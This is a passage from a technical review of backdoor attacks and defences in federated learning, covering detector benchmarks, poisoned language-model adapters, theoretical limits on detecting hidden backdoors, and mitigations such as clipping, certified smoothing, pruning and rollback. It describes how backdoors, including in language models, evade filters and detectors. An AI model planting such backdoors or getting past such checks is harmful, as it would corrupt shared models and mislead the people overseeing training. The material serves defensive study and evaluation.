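The shared centre helps participants whose data is mostly poisoned, because the largest group in their own data would be the poisoned one. In one test, poisoned examples made up most of the data at 60% of the participants. Participants found 99% of the poisoned examples with the shared centre and 11% without it. The method fails if most of the data is poisoned at every participant.

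The main experiments used 25 participants and four collections of questions and answers, with 10% of each participant's data poisoned. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and attack success fell to zero in all 16 combinations of data and trigger. With Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed, attack success stayed above 90% in most of these tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested ProtegoFed on nine language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using one of the collections, and attack success was zero for all of them.

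In the test where ProtegoFed found 92% of the poisoned examples, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. Losing clean data seems to harm the model little, because filtering reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when none of the data was poisoned. But the method requires every participant and the coordinator to be honest. A malicious participant could skip the filtering, so a coordinator would still have to inspect the adapters.

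### Weights or behaviour?

Chen et al. and Tao et al. believe that an inspector can identify malicious adapters from their weights, but Biswas et al. argue that the inspector has to run an adapter and judge what it does.

The paper's best evidence comes from another weight-based classifier, which uses properties such as how concentrated an adapter's changes are and was trained on correctly labelled adapters from the paper's own experiments. It reliably recognised an attacker who ignored the adapters it received from its neighbours. When the attacker averaged those adapters into its own, as honest participants do, the classifier detected none of 22 malicious adapters, although the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the missing averaging instead of the backdoor. CHORUS detected the attacker who averaged in every round.

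This result doesn't rule out every weight-based method. With a coordinator, all participants start each round from the same shared adapter, so Safe-FedLLM can't have relied on the absence of averaging. It probably detects the effects of training on harmful answers, while FedGraph detects similarities between accomplices. Both signals are useful, but neither would necessarily reveal a single participant planting a backdoor with a rare trigger.

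The evidence for detecting hidden triggers is stronger for judging behaviour, but so far it covers only refusals, and the inspector has to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Judging behaviour also takes more time. CHORUS made training three to four times slower, while FedGraph slowed it by about 20% and Safe-FedLLM by 3%, each measured in its own experiments.

### Training split by layers

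All four methods assume that each participant trains an adapter for a complete model. Some systems instead divide the model by layers, so that each participant holds one slice and passes its output to the next. Research from 2026 shows that a participant holding only one slice can plant a backdoor in the complete model.

CHORUS couldn't test such a slice alone, because it needs a complete model to answer its prompts. Most detectors that compare participants, including FedGraph, Krum and FLAME, compare their changes to the same parameters, but parties with different slices have no parameters in common. Safe-FedLLM reads only the first layer, which most parties wouldn't hold. ProtegoFed needs every participant to calculate last-layer gradients for its own examples. The parties could still test the assembled model, as BaFFLe's testers do, but a failed test wouldn't reveal whose slice contained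 the backdoor.

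## What detection rates have been measured

Most published detection rates come from the detectors' own designers, who each choose their own data, attackers and settings. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Some well-known detectors did badly in these tests, and several of the results are easy to misread.

### Six detectors on CIFAR-10

In the main tests, 100 participants with heterogeneous data train an image network called ResNet-18, and 10 of them are malicious. The coordinator picks 10 participants at random each round. It sees every update but has no clean data. Each defence runs for 300 rounds without an attack, so that the model can adjust to it, and then for another 300 under attack. The attackers don't know which defence the coordinator uses, so they can't adapt to it.

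The table shows the results for a fixed pixel patch. The attack success rate is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Without a defence, it was 58.2%.

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate, rounds without attackers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 7.7% | 39.0% |
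| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5% | 51.9% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 39.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 68.2% |

The researchers gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real coordinator would know, and it removed exactly that many. For every malicious update it missed, it removed an honest one instead, so its precision equals its detection rate. In rounds without attackers it removed nothing, so its false alarm rate was zero by design.

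FLDetector had a detection rate of 20.0% and a precision of 40.0% for all five kinds of trigger in the benchmark, which is suspiciously uniform. Counting participants would give exactly these figures if FLDetector had flagged the same five in every test, two of them malicious. The figures may therefore reflect a single early decision about which participants to flag, unaffected by the choice of trigger.

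### A detector that flags almost everyone

When the triggers were rare but real images, BackdoorIndicator had one of its highest detection rates, 99.2% of malicious updates, with a precision of 13.6%. This is no better than flagging every update in the rounds that contain attackers. Random selection should make attackers about 15% of the participants in those rounds, so flagging every update would detect all the malicious ones with a precision of about 15%.

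The two figures also show how many attackers those rounds can have contained. If a share s of the updates was malicious, BackdoorIndicator correctly flagged 0.992s of all updates. These made up 13.6% of everything it flagged, so it flagged

$$\frac{0.992\,s}{0.136}\approx 7.3\,s$$

of all updates. This can't be more than 100%, so s was at most 13.7%. That is slightly below the expected 15%, which may be due to chance. At 13.7%, BackdoorIndicator would have flagged every update in those rounds.

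The false alarm rate of 99.1% in rounds without attackers is consistent with this. Dao and colleagues don't name the data set they used to measure false alarm rates, but most of the rates are close to those implied by the CIFAR-10 precision figures.

In the test with rare images, the attack success rate was 24.4% with BackdoorIndicator and 46.6% without a defence. This doesn't show that the detector recognised the attackers, because discarding almost every update also keeps out most of the backdoor, though it stops the model from learning. The same caution applies to the other tests in which BackdoorIndicator had a very high detection rate and low attack success.

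### Filtering that helps the attacker

With the fixed pixel patch, attacks succeeded more often against BackdoorIndicator, FLAME and DeepSight than against plain averaging. This may be because the defenses' low precision means they remove many honest updates, which can raise the malicious share of those that remain. Suppose that 137 of every 1,000 updates are malicious, the largest share that fits the calculation above. FLAME flags 11.5% of the malicious updates, or about 16. Since these are 4.1% of everything it flags, it must flag about 384 updates, 368 of them honest. Removing the flagged updates leaves 121 malicious and 495 honest ones, so the malicious share rises from 14% to 20%.

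The next table repeats this calculation for every detector.

| Detector | Honest updates flagged (calculated) | Malicious share of accepted updates (calculated) | Attack success (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | 88% | 31% | 81.6% |
| FLAME | 43% | 20% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 23% | 16% | 68.2% |
| No defence | 0% | 14% | 58.2% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 12% | 51.9% |
| RFLBAT | 16% | 11% | 39.0% |
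| Multi-Krum | 3% | 3% | 12.2% |

Attack success falls in the same order as the malicious share, except in the top two rows. The 31% for BackdoorIndicator is the least certain value, because BackdoorIndicator accepted so few updates that a small change in the assumed number of attackers would change the percentage a lot.

A filter increases the malicious share of the remaining updates whenever its precision is lower than the share of attackers in the round. The detection rate alone isn't enough to tell whether this has happened. BackdoorIndicator detected two-thirds of the malicious updates, but they still made up a larger share of the updates after filtering than before.

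FLAME flagged about 3.8 of the ten updates in each round. When it finds a cluster, it keeps at least six updates, so it can flag at most four. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 38% of the malicious updates. FLAME caught 11.5%, so the malicious updates were probably nearer the middle of the cluster than many honest ones.

### When the trigger already works

Multi-Krum detected between 81.8% and 84.5% of malicious updates for all five kinds of trigger. Attack success nevertheless ranged from 3.4% to 100%.

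The 100% figure came from the IBA attack, which adjusts its trigger to the shared model instead of using a fixed patch. Dao and colleagues suggest that this trigger resembles natural features of the target class. It changed the model's answer up to 60% of the time even before the attackers submitted any poisoned updates. Part of the attack therefore exploits a weakness in the ordinary model, which removing malicious updates can't fix.

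The cause of the rise from 60% to 100% is less clear. The malicious updates that Multi-Krum accepted may have strengthened the model's response to the trigger, or the attackers may have improved the trigger as they received newer models. A run in which the coordinator removed every malicious update would help separate the two explanations, but the published tables don't include one. BackdoorIndicator detected 99.3% of the malicious updates in the same attack, and the success rate was still 100%.

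A3FL, another attack with an optimised trigger, succeeded 60.5% of the time against Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum found about as many malicious updates as before, but finding them did less to stop the attack. The researchers write that precision and recall fall to near-random or ineffective levels against such attacks, but Multi-Krum's rates hardly changed.

### Different results on handwriting

Dao and colleagues repeated the detection tests on handwriting from 3,550 people, again with 10% of participants malicious. The coordinator picked 30 people per round, and the network was much smaller than ResNet-18. These are the results for the fixed patch.

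| Detector | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, handwriting | Precision, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 13.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 10.6% |

DeepSight ranked last on CIFAR-10 but first on the handwriting data, where Multi-Krum missed about three-quarters of the malicious updates even though it was again given the number to remove. The CIFAR-10 results alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for handwriting.

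About 10% of the updates in this test's attacked rounds should be malicious, so flagging participants at random would give a precision of about 10%. FLDetector's 10.6% is hardly better. It relies on each participant's past updates, but with 30 of 3,550 participants selected each round, each one takes part about once in 118 rounds on average. The test lasted 100 rounds, so most participants would have appeared at most once.

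A detector can also have a high detection rate against an attack that rarely succeeds even without a defence. DeepSight detected 93.7% of the malicious updates when each attacker used only one piece of the trigger. With no defence, that attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on handwriting when tested with the whole trigger, so the detection rate is weak evidence that DeepSight would prevent harm. The handwriting table doesn't report attack success with the detectors in use, so it doesn't show how much Multi-Krum's missed updates mattered.

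### Repeated and one-off attacks

Robust aggregation rules don't flag participants, so studies can measure only their effect on the attack. In the repeated attack, malicious participants train on poisoned data whenever the coordinator selects them. In the one-off attack, they take part in only one round and scale up their updates. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with the fixed patch.

| Rule | Repeated attack, last 30 rounds | Repeated attack, highest | Rounds above 50% after the repeated attack | One-off attack |
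|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 | 23.3% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% |

The trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging against the repeated attack. Testing either the trimmed mean or Krum against only one of these attacks would be misleading.

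In the fourth column, the backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended under plain averaging, but for only six under the median. Dao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate experiment when they changed the server learning rate, which sets how far the coordinator moves the shared model towards the combined update. A higher rate let the backdoor in faster and made the model forget it faster. The researchers used the same value for all defences that have this setting, but they don't list which ones do. This setting could therefore explain some of the difference between the rules, or between a detector and plain averaging.

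Krum's effectiveness also depended on the data and the trigger. On handwriting, it kept the success rate of the fixed-patch trigger below 1% in both kinds of attack. But when the triggers were rare real images, the repeated attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with Krum, compared with 91.6% with plain averaging. A malicious update trained on rare handwriting may not look unusual if honest people write in unusual ways too.

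These rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In one set of tests, models trained from scratch reached 74.8% accuracy with plain averaging, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median.

### Acceptance rates in a second study

Lian and colleagues also tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but they report the share of malicious updates each one accepted. The results below are averages over five runs, measured at the end of a 200-round attack in which four of the 100 participants were attackers and each used the whole trigger. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 87.0%.

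| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% | 86.5% |
| Clipping with noise | 100% | 71.5% | 86.6% |

Multi-Krum rejected about 95% of malicious updates here, compared with 83% in BackFed, but part of the difference comes from removing more updates than necessary. This version wasn't given the number of attackers and always removed two updates out of ten, while a round contained 0.4 malicious updates on average. In ten rounds, it would therefore remove about 4 malicious updates and 16 honest ones, for a false alarm rate of about 17% and a precision of about 19%.

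The gap is much larger for FLAME, which rejected 78% of malicious updates in this study and 11.5% in BackFed.

### Why FLAME's results differ

BackFed had more attackers, and attackers can form the core of FLAME's cluster if their updates are similar. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, about 39% of attacked rounds contain at least two attackers, compared with 14% when there are four attackers in total.

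This can't explain the whole gap. With 10 attackers, about 41% of malicious updates come from rounds with only one attacker. FLAME detected 11.5% of all malicious updates, so even if every detection came from those rounds, it missed at least 70% of the malicious updates in them.

Local training also differed. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues had malicious participants train for three times as many passes over their data as honest ones. Dao and colleagues give their training times only in their published code. Longer training may have moved the malicious updates further from the rest and made them easier to reject. But when Lian and colleagues tested FLAME on digits and clothing, malicious participants trained for as many passes as honest ones, and FLAME still accepted only about 20% of the malicious updates, so extra training doesn't seem necessary for FLAME to work well.

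The share of poisoned images was about four times as large in BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, which should normally make malicious updates easier to notice. The difference in share therefore doesn't explain why detection was lower in those tests.

The implementation is therefore a likely cause of the very low rate. BackFed's version of FLAME detected 69.4% of malicious updates on handwriting, so the problem may be specific to ResNet-18. This network contains batch normalization layers, which keep running averages of the values that pass through them. These averages are sent with the model, but they aren't ordinary trained parameters, and they can distort the result if a detector includes them when it compares updates. Lian and colleagues' first implementation passed the averages through the defences, which broke the CIFAR-10 runs, so they had to correct the code and repeat them. Dao and colleagues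 don't explain how their version of FLAME handles these averages, but they acknowledge that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that poor tuning could make it reject honest updates.

The better result also calls for caution. When FLAME finds no valid cluster, Lian and colleagues' version leaves the model unchanged for that round, which amounts to rejecting every update. They don't report how often this happened or how many honest updates FLAME rejected. Clean accuracy was 81.5% with FLAME and 85.7% for similar models trained without a defence, so FLAME may have discarded many honest updates. Running both versions of FLAME on the same stored updates would show whether the code or the attack caused the difference between the two results.

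### Accepted updates with little influence

FLTrust accepted almost three times as many malicious updates as FLAME, yet the attack succeeded less often against FLTrust. This is probably because FLTrust accepts any update with a positive trust score but gives little weight to those with low scores.

The share of the total weight that malicious updates receive is a better measure of their influence:

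$$I=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}a_i}{\sum_{i}a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight the defence gives to participant i, or 0 if it rejects the update. Suppose a round has one malicious update with a trust score of 0.05 and nine honest ones with scores of 0.30. FLTrust accepts all ten, but the malicious update receives 0.05/2.75, or about 1.8% of the weight, compared with 10% under plain averaging. If FLAME rejects four honest updates and keeps the other six, including the malicious one, the malicious update's share rises to one-sixth, or about 17%, because fewer honest updates share the weight.

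The weight given to malicious updates is only a rough guide to their effect on the model. Clipping with noise accepts every update and weights them all equally, but it scales down the large ones. A detector may also accept mainly the malicious updates with the weakest backdoors. The acceptance rate therefore needs to be reported with both the attack success rate and the share of honest updates that the defence rejected.

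### Errors in published code

Some published detection rates may be wrong. Dao and colleagues found a mistake in the code for an attack called 3DFed, which made its copy of DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. Any comparison that used this code would have made 3DFed look harder to detect than it was. The code for another attack, A3FL, produced poisoned images with values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly less effective when the researchers fixed this.

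Dao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the abstract of a later version of BackFed, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated the attacks' reported performance, and that several popular methods did less well under standardized conditions. They also report that some defences greatly reduce accuracy or take too long to combine the updates.

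The benchmark could contain mistakes, as its designers acknowledge. Its detection tables give a single value for each test and don't show how much results vary between runs, so a difference of a few percentage points between two detectors is not strong evidence that one is better.

### Missing measurements

All these rates come from simulations in which the researchers knew which participants were malicious. An operator of a deployed system can count how many updates a detector flags, but can't calculate a detection rate without also knowing how many malicious updates the detector missed.

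The simulated attackers also made up a fairly large share of participants, at 10% in BackFed and 4% in the tests by Lian and colleagues, compared with 0.01% in the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Detectors that compare participants may behave differently when attackers are that rare.

Models in BackFed have fewer than 20 million parameters. Dao and colleagues attacked two small language models, one that predicts the next word on Reddit and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Attack success stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, but they didn't report detection rates for these tasks. Detection rates for larger language models come from the adapter experiments, which simulated only 10 to 16 participants. No comparable benchmark covers participants who train all the parameters of a large model.

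Lesaignoux and colleagues report a higher detection rate, close to 100%, for their verifiable filter. But their attackers were trying to reduce the model's accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well the filter detects backdoors.

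## What can be proved, and how to limit a backdoor nobody caught

Better detectors may catch some of the backdoors that today's detectors miss. Several mathematical results set limits on detection, though each depends on assumptions that federated learning may not meet. A coordinator also needs ways to weaken a backdoor without knowing who planted it.

### Checking a network against every input

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) considers an inspector who has a network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. The network consists of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. The inspector must decide whether f and g agree on every input made up of n numbers between 0 and 1. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

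The proof uses 3-SAT, a puzzle about true-or-false variables. Each rule involves three variables, and the question is whether any combination of values satisfies all the rules. Any such puzzle can be turned into a network that disagrees with g exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Sixty variables have about 10¹⁸ combinations, so an inspector trying a billion per second would need up to 37 years.

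The theorem concerns the worst case, so an inspector might still find most backdoors in networks that come from ordinary training. Its definition of a backdoor also includes every disagreement with g, even ordinary mistakes. A coordinator's problem is different because it doesn't have g, but a method that usually works would be good enough.

A related result is that, if inputs are uniformly distributed, a network can have a backdoor in such a small region of the input space that a gradient-guided search is very unlikely to find it. For example, a ReLU unit with ten inputs between 0 and 1 might activate only if they add up to more than 9.5, which happens for about three in 10 billion random inputs. For all other inputs the unit's gradient would be zero, so the gradient could not guide the search toward the backdoor.

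Wang and colleagues also link backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool an ordinary model. If changes of length at most ε can fool the model on a set of k inputs, then a change to one layer's weights can produce the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs. The size of this weight change is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where ρ measures how distinct the inputs look to that layer. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many outputs as there are examples, counting the ordinary ones whose answers must stay the same. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that would be a layer with more than 50,000 outputs, so the theorem doesn't directly cover most image models.

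### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor in two situations.

If the bank can only run the model, the company can add a check for a digital signature to it. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This method works for any model, but the proof doesn't cover a bank that reads the weights.

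The other construction works even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but chooses its random numbers dishonestly. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units.

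A single participant in federated training has much less control than the company. The coordinator chooses the model's structure and starting parameters, so the participant can't choose the random numbers that the second construction needs. The coordinator also averages the participant's update with others, and honest participants then train the result further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor can survive further training of a finished model, but their proof doesn't cover averaging with other models. They leave open how far the backdoors hidden in random numbers can survive further training.

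A coordinator also has evidence that the bank lacks, because it can compare an update with the model it sent out and with the other updates from the same round. These theorems therefore don't rule out the coordinator finding a participant's backdoor, though none of this proves that it would. They apply more directly to whoever supplies the starting model, such as the publisher of a language model for which participants train adapters.

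An attacker who can only poison data has even less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style, so blocking individual examples doesn't help. If training on 500 labelled examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

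The proof assumes that the trigger rule affects training only through the labels and that the defender can see the model and knows the training procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and the defender's accuracy in reconstructing the rule rose together for an easy rule and stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. But a coordinator rarely has 500 triggered examples. The result also doesn't cover noticing that a backdoor exists, as opposed to working out its trigger rule, or participants who alter parameters directly.

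### An error that no rule can avoid

Heterogeneous data also limits how accurate the result can be. Suppose the data of 20 participants favours the value 1 for some parameter, and the data of the other 80 favours 0. If the 20 are malicious, the best value for the honest participants is 0. But if the 20 are honest and have unusual data, and 20 of the other 80 are malicious, the honest average is 20/80, or 0.25. The coordinator receives the same updates in both cases, so it can't tell which is true. The best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in either case.

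Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this idea into a lower bound. They describe the honest participants' data with two numbers, G and B, such that for every model

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i-\nabla L_H\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

Here H is the set of honest participants, $L_i$ is participant i's loss and $L_H$ is their average loss. G limits how much honest gradients differ at the best model, and B limits how quickly the differences grow away from it. If f of n participants are malicious, any method that guarantees an error of at most ε must satisfy

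$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

The error is how far the honest participants' average loss is above its lowest possible value. The theorem assumes this loss is smooth and curves upwards from a single lowest point, with curvature of at least μ. The table gives the minimum error for 100 participants when μ = 1 and G² = 0.8.

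| Malicious participants | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.300 | No guarantee possible |

Doubling G would make every error in the table four times as large. In a test on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each participant images of only one digit. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all failed once more than a quarter of participants were malicious, even after an extra step that averaged similar updates. The older theory had put the limit at half.

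*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) extends the analysis to rules with any value of κ, the measure of robustness that Bareilles and colleagues use. It proves that an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable if we know only κ about the rule, because small errors can push the model the same way in every round.

These bounds show that robust aggregation can't be guaranteed in general to recover the model honest participants would have trained alone. Like the guarantees for Krum and FLTrust, they don't establish whether a backdoor will survive.

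### Combining a filter with further training

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues propose two thresholds for δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A filter or robust aggregation rule stops backdoors with δ above $\delta_1$, and further training on clean data removes those with δ below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1$ is 40 and $\delta_2$ is 25, a backdoor with a δ of 30 falls in the gap between them and survives both defences. Better training that raised $\delta_2$ to 45 would close the gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences does close it.

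The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 participants, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before submitting their own. The coordinator had 2,000 clean images for further training, slightly fewer than the average participant had. The table shows results with eight attackers. The Multi-Metrics filter scores updates by two kinds of distance and by cosine similarity, then keeps the 30% with the lowest scores.

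| Filter | Attack success, filter alone | Attack success, with further training | Accuracy, filter alone | Accuracy, with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 26.9% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3% | 35.5% | 78.6% | 79.6% |

Further training alone left attack success at 98.7%, so the combination did far better than either part. The combinations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from the 84.6% measured with no defence. Results were similar when participants had heterogeneous data, with attack success between 13% and 38%.

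Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, but they appear to count an attack as successful only if it works more than half the time. A backdoor that works on a third of triggered inputs could still be very useful to an attacker. The pairing that used norm clipping instead of the filter did worse, with four attackers reaching a 68% success rate.

The results support the conjecture but don't prove it, and δ alone may not predict whether a backdoor survives. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with rarer triggers lasted longer under honest training, so two backdoors with the same δ could respond differently to further training.

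### Clipping with noise

A coordinator can also limit every update without trying to identify the malicious ones. It clips and averages the updates, then adds a small random number to each parameter to disrupt any malicious changes that remain.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping alone reduced a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy. A backdoor in a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets worked 43% of the time with clipping and about 35% when noise was added. Three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Clipping with noise also did little against the repeated attacks in Lian and colleagues' tests.

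Adding more noise weakens backdoors further but also interferes with honest learning. On the Reddit comments, noise strong enough to give each participant a formal privacy guarantee reduced backdoor success to between 43% and 55%. In another test, ordinary accuracy was 62% with this kind of noise, significantly lower than with clipping.

Adding noise doesn't reduce accuracy equally on all images. Wang and colleagues gave some honest participants correctly labelled photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker wanted the model to classify as trucks. Noise stopped the backdoor, but stronger noise reduced accuracy on these planes more than on ordinary images.

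### Certified smoothing

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to obtain a mathematical guarantee for individual predictions. The coordinator clips the whole combined model, rather than the separate updates, after every round and adds noise after every round except the last. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and decides each prediction by a vote among their outputs.

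If the vote is decisive enough, CRFL certifies that the same answer would have won without the attack, provided that the attackers changed their training examples by less than a certain distance r. For R identical attackers, the paper's formula simplifies to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2C}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two answers, adjusted for sampling error, and σ is the noise in the attacked round. The factor a measures each attacker's influence, which depends on its weight in the average, how far it scales up its update, how long it trains, and what share of its data it poisons. L limits how strongly a change to an example affects the gradient. C starts at 1 and shrinks with each honest round after the attack.

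Suppose 70% of the copies output "car" and 10% output "truck". If these shares become 90% and 5%, r grows by about half. Doubling the number of attackers halves r.

The certificate only covers attacks in which all attackers strike in the same single round and behave honestly otherwise, and the coordinator has to assume limits on their number and influence. The proof also requires a convex loss, so the experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than the networks in most backdoor studies. The theorem allows for altered labels, but the experiments used a value of L calculated for examples whose labels stay the same, so the reported distances don't cover an attacker who relabels images. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that it matches the answer an unattacked model would have given.

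More training noise gives larger certified distances but lower accuracy, while the final vote hardly affects accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CRFL with ten participants, four of them malicious. CRFL's accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 73.9% for the geometric median, and 67.5% of CRFL's predictions were both correct and certified. Each CRFL prediction also requires running 1,000 copies of the model, which would be slow for a large network.

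### Reversing disputed changes

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) has the coordinator count how many participants want to raise each parameter and how many want to lower it. If the two counts differ by less than a threshold θ, the coordinator reverses the combined change:

$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_k \text{sign}(\Delta_{k,j})\right|\ge\theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

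where η is the server learning rate and $\Delta_{k,j}$ is participant k's change to parameter j.

For example, suppose four honest participants raise a parameter by 0.01, five lower it by 0.01, and a malicious one raises it by 1. The average change is +0.099, almost entirely because of the attacker. Because the participants are split evenly on the direction, the coordinator reverses the average and changes the parameter by −0.099. The method assumes that honest participants agree on which way to move the parameters that matter for the main task.

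That is a strong assumption when data is heterogeneous. If ten honest participants disagree at random and θ is 4, the coordinator reverses 66% of the parameters. In the million-parameter example, a hidden change of 30s spread evenly over the model would then move the model about 0.9s in the attacker's direction, compared with 3s under plain averaging. But if honest participants agreed on an equally small change to each parameter, the rule would shrink that change by the same factor, so it would slow honest learning as much as it weakened the backdoor.

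### Pruning and retraining

Clipping, certified smoothing and reversed learning rates all act while the model is training. If a backdoor is already in the finished model, the coordinator can try to remove it by pruning, which means running the model on clean data and deleting the least active neurons, since some may respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning then retrains the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

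Pruning works only if the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. Some of these neurons may also help the model recognise rare but legitimate inputs, such as striped cars. If the clean data contains no striped cars, the coordinator's accuracy tests won't show whether pruning has made the model worse at recognising them. Wang and colleagues add that suitable clean data may be hard to obtain in federated training, because it has to represent everyone's data.

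Retraining without pruning moves the whole model towards one trained only on clean data. Fenaux and colleagues adapted a method that starts with large training steps, but these steps often destroyed the weights of federated models, so they limited the size of each gradient. This version removed a backdoor planted by one ordinary attacker among 20. When a single attacker had prepared for retraining, the backdoor still worked 87.5% of the time, and accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 83.0% without a defence. Fenaux and colleagues expect combining pruning and retraining to fail against the same kind of attacker, because both remove weak backdoors more easily than strong ones, but they didn't test this.

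A coordinator can't measure attack success without the trigger, so it needs another way to decide when to stop retraining. In these tests, stopping when clean accuracy was highest worked well. Increasing the clean data beyond 4% of the total training data hardly helped.

### When the alarm comes late

If someone discovers a backdoor after many rounds, an earlier model may not contain it. Going back to that model is usually a better first step than trying to repair the current one, since even careful retraining may leave a strong backdoor in place. A reasonable order is:

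1. Pause training and stop using the model wherever a triggered mistake could do harm. Keep all saved models, stored updates and records of who took part in each round.
2. Test the saved models on any confirmed triggered inputs. Suppose the trigger works 70% of the time in round 500, 12% in round 420 and 1% in round 400 and every earlier saved model. The coordinator could return to round 380 to leave a margin, at the cost of 120 rounds of training.
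3. Before resuming, use tracing methods such as FLForensics to look for the participants responsible. If honest participants may hold poisoned data, they need to filter it first.
4. If no saved model is clean, or nobody knows the trigger, prune or retrain the earliest model that is accurate enough to use. Test the result on ordinary inputs, rare legitimate inputs and, if possible, every part of the trigger.
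5. Resume training with a filter and clipping, and keep saving models often enough to go back again.

Subtracting a malicious participant's updates from the current model isn't a reliable way to remove a backdoor. Honest participants calculated their later updates from a model that already contained it, so those updates depend on it too.

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent a rollback, because the coordinator still has the shared model from each round. Participants who train adapters can also discard every adapter and start again from the original language model, which never changed. This removes any backdoor that the adapters added, but not one that was in the original model.

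## How to test a detector before relying on it

A published detection rate describes one experiment, with its own data, attackers and settings. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector needs to measure its detection rate again under conditions close to their own. Testers need to set the threshold before they see which updates are malicious, because adjusting it afterward will make the detector look better than it is.

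### Fix the attacker and the data

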